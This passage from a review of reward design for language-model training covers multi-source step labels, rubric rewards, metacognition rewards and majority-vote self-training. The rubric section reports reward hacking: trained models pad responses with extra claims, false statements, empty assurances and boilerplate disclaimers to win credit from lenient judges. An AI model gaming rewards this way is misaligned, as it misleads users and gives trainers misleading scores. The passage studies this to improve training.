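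The researchers had a small model write 351,000 attempts and collected several rough labels for each step. A judge model labelled the steps under three sets of instructions with different background information, and three smaller models supplied labels from completions. All the sources used the right final answer. The majority decided the label, and two measures estimated how reliable it was:

agreement on a step = 1 − variance of its labels

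agreement nearby = average agreement on the 20 most similar steps

If six sources agree, the first measure is 1. It falls to 0.86 if they split five to one, and to 0.75 if they split evenly. The second measure looks for steps with similar wording and, in some versions, similar genes. Together they divide the steps into four groups:

| | Sources mostly agree on similar steps | Sources often disagree on similar steps |
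|---|---|---|
| Sources agree on this step | P1 | P2 |
| Sources disagree on this step | P3 | P4 |

Chan and colleagues used the groups to choose a smaller, more balanced set of attempts, and to ignore some of the labels during training. They then tested the reward models on a line of cells that was not in the training data. Each model chose among eight attempts at a question:

| Method | Average F1 |
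|---|---|
| Most common answer | 55.6% |
| Reward models trained on PRM800K | about 57.5% |
| One source of labels, 351,000 attempts | 62.0% |
| All sources, 351,000 attempts | 64.0% |
| All sources, 100,000 selected attempts | about 64.5% |

Labels from biology clearly helped, as did combining several sources. Selecting the data mainly reduced the training needed, since it raised accuracy by only about half a point. When a different model wrote the attempts, versions trained on selected data scored 68.4% and 69.7%, slightly below the 70.6% from the full set.

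The groups contained useful information. Training only on the P1 labels, about 62% of the total, scored almost as well as training on all of them. Adding the P3 labels improved the result, although training on P3 labels alone worked badly. So a disputed label can still be useful if the sources agree on similar steps.

As with the earlier consensus filter, the sources could still share mistakes, because three of them were the same judge with different instructions and the completions came from related models. Chan and colleagues worried about models that invent a biological mechanism and guess the right answer. Their main tests checked only final answers, so those results don't show whether the reward model would detect an invented mechanism.

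### Rewarding a response for meeting written criteria

Where no single answer is right, a trainer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. A judge model decides which criteria the response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reward, which is:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

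Suppose a rubric for a question about a swollen knee gives 5 points for naming the main possible causes, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics without a diagnosis. A response that does everything except explain when to seek urgent care earns 7/10.

Writing a rubric for every task takes a lot of work. In a sample of 500 tasks, Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per task. If an expert spent two minutes on each criterion, writing rubrics for the roughly 32,000 tasks they trained on would take about 28,000 hours. Language models often write the rubrics instead, as they did here, but then the reward depends on whether the criteria they write cover what matters.

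Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Judges often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, or when they inferred something the response never stated. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that judges gave high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was missing.

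To monitor this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger held-out judge to grade the same responses as the training judge every 20 updates. One judge may always be more generous, so the warning sign is a gap between their scores that grows during training.

A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8% of tasks. Without the rubrics, the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91.

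About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, but the rubric's weighting is a convincing explanation because a model can satisfy many such criteria just by adding text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of adding a standard disclaimer to satisfy a safety criterion. Such rubrics can therefore teach a model to waste words, and a length penalty would not teach it which claims to leave out.

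### Rewarding general habits

A trainer could avoid writing a rubric for every task by rewarding habits that help with many tasks. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, tried this. (Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking.) During training, the model has to list the knowledge relevant to a question, write a plan and then answer. If it gets stuck or notices a gap, it can add the missing knowledge in a separate section. The reward adds three scores, each between 0 and 1:

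- Knowledge is the share of the required facts that the model lists at the start or adds later.
- Regulation is how closely the answer follows the plan, with a 30% reduction if the model skips its own process.
- Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a medical question requires five facts. The model lists three, adds a fourth later, mostly follows its plan and answers correctly. It earns 0.80 for the facts, 0.75 for following the plan and 1 for the correct answer, a total of 2.55. This reward can favour a wrong answer over a right one, because a wrong answer with all the facts and a faithfully followed plan would earn 2, while a right answer with neither would earn 1.

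The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on about 32,000 science and medical questions. On ten benchmarks in those subjects, the new reward raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average from 64.6% to 67.6%, while training on correctness alone raised it to 65.0%. The advantage was largest on three benchmarks graded with rubrics, where the average rose from 61.2% to 64.9% with the new reward but fell to 59.6% with correctness alone. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems also rose by 8 to 9 points, although the training included no dedicated mathematics set.

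These are good results for such a general method, but the method still needs material written for each question. GPT-5.1 was given the reference answer to every training question and wrote a list of required facts. For a child with an underactive thyroid and a swollen neck, one listed fact is that a defect in hormone production typically causes this combination, which almost gives away the diagnosis. The knowledge score therefore works much like a rubric. This may be why removing the correctness score lowered the science average relatively little, from 67.6% to 66.5%.

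The method also relies heavily on a judge model, which was Qwen3.5-397B in the main experiments. When the original version of the 9-billion-parameter model acted as the judge instead, the gain fell from 3.8 points to 2.1 in science and from 1.7 to 0.6 in medicine. The large judge was also used to measure the improvement in knowledge and planning on other tasks, so those measurements could share its biases and are weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

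The regulation score is the weakest part. It measures whether the answer follows the plan, even if the plan is bad. In one published example, about whether diethyl ether reacts with sodium, the last step of the model's plan is to conclude that "Nothing happens" is correct, so the answer was almost certain to follow the plan. The score also doesn't reward a model for abandoning a bad plan, which makes it a poor signal for when to change approach.

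### Useful in one subject, wasteful in another

Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the same habits help in every subject. Both models improved on average outside their training subjects, but scores fell slightly on FOLIO and ProofWriter, two tests of logical reasoning. FOLIO's problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so listing outside knowledge would add little and might introduce distractions, although the study didn't test this explanation.

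Sun and colleagues compared judges with and without extended reasoning. Each cell shows the F1 score without it and then with it:

| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Analogies | Abductive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 to 73.6 | 26.9 to 45.1 | 37.9 to 28.4 | 19.0 to 5.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 to 76.0 | 38.9 to 49.9 | 50.0 to 52.1 | 24.7 to 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 to 76.5 | 40.1 to 47.9 | 53.5 to 57.3 | 22.0 to 32.9 |
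| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 to 80.1 | 52.7 to 67.2 | 38.6 to 40.7 | 54.4 to 69.7 |

Extra reasoning helped every judge in mathematics and physics, but it made some of the smaller judges worse at the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that analogies depend on simple relations between meanings and that longer reasoning leads to overthinking. This explanation fits only some of the results, because four of the seven judges they tested improved on analogies. The value of extra reasoning seems to depend on both the subject and the model.

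The value of rechecking also depends on the subject. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong 20% of the time. In arithmetic, it can repeat the calculation another way and might correct half of its errors, raising accuracy by 10 points. If it is recalling what a court decided, a second attempt draws on the same memory and might correct one error in twenty, raising accuracy by one point. Looking up the judgment would be much more useful. A fixed reward for rechecking would give both rechecks the same credit.

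Switching approaches also means different things in different subjects. In a proof, it often means that the first method has stalled, while in a policy essay, moving from the case for a tax to the case against it is part of the task. A penalty on switching would make the essay one-sided, so the trainer would have to set a different penalty for each subject or judge each switch by what it contributes.

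### Agreement among a model's own answers

A trainer with no labels can reward a model for giving consistent answers. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and attempts that match it get a reward of 1. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. When it is wrong, training makes it more common, so the next label looks more certain.

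*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME with majority-vote labels, nearly all of which were wrong. By the end of training, almost all the model's attempts at a problem gave the same answer, and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

GRPO can make matters worse by reinforcing the weakest majorities most strongly, as it does with rare successes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives no positive label unless one answer is clearly dominant. This would help when a model is guessing, but it can't catch an error the model makes confidently every time.

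*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) explains that such labels often work anyway because unrelated errors on different questions tend to cancel out over a large batch. In five models, the updates from majority-vote labels pointed in the same direction as those from true labels, within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels also left the direction intact, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it.

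This doesn't rule out a collapse later in training, because one update can point in the right direction even if hundreds of updates on the same questions eventually teach the model its own mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance first improved with majority-vote labels, then fell rapidly as the labels got worse. When the researchers excluded the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

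Errors with a common cause are a particular risk in subjects that depend on knowledge and judgement. A model that applies American law to British cases will make related mistakes on many questions, and its attempts at the same question may all agree. Gadetsky and colleagues scored reasoning steps without labels to locate mistakes, but they tested this method only on mathematics, so their results don't show how it would handle such errors.

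Two good essays rarely match, so a trainer can't score them by counting identical answers. A judge model could score them instead, but Wilson found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every question, including those from a learned reward model, did measurably worse than majority votes. A judge that scores confident prose higher would push every essay towards it, and a larger batch wouldn't cancel out this bias.
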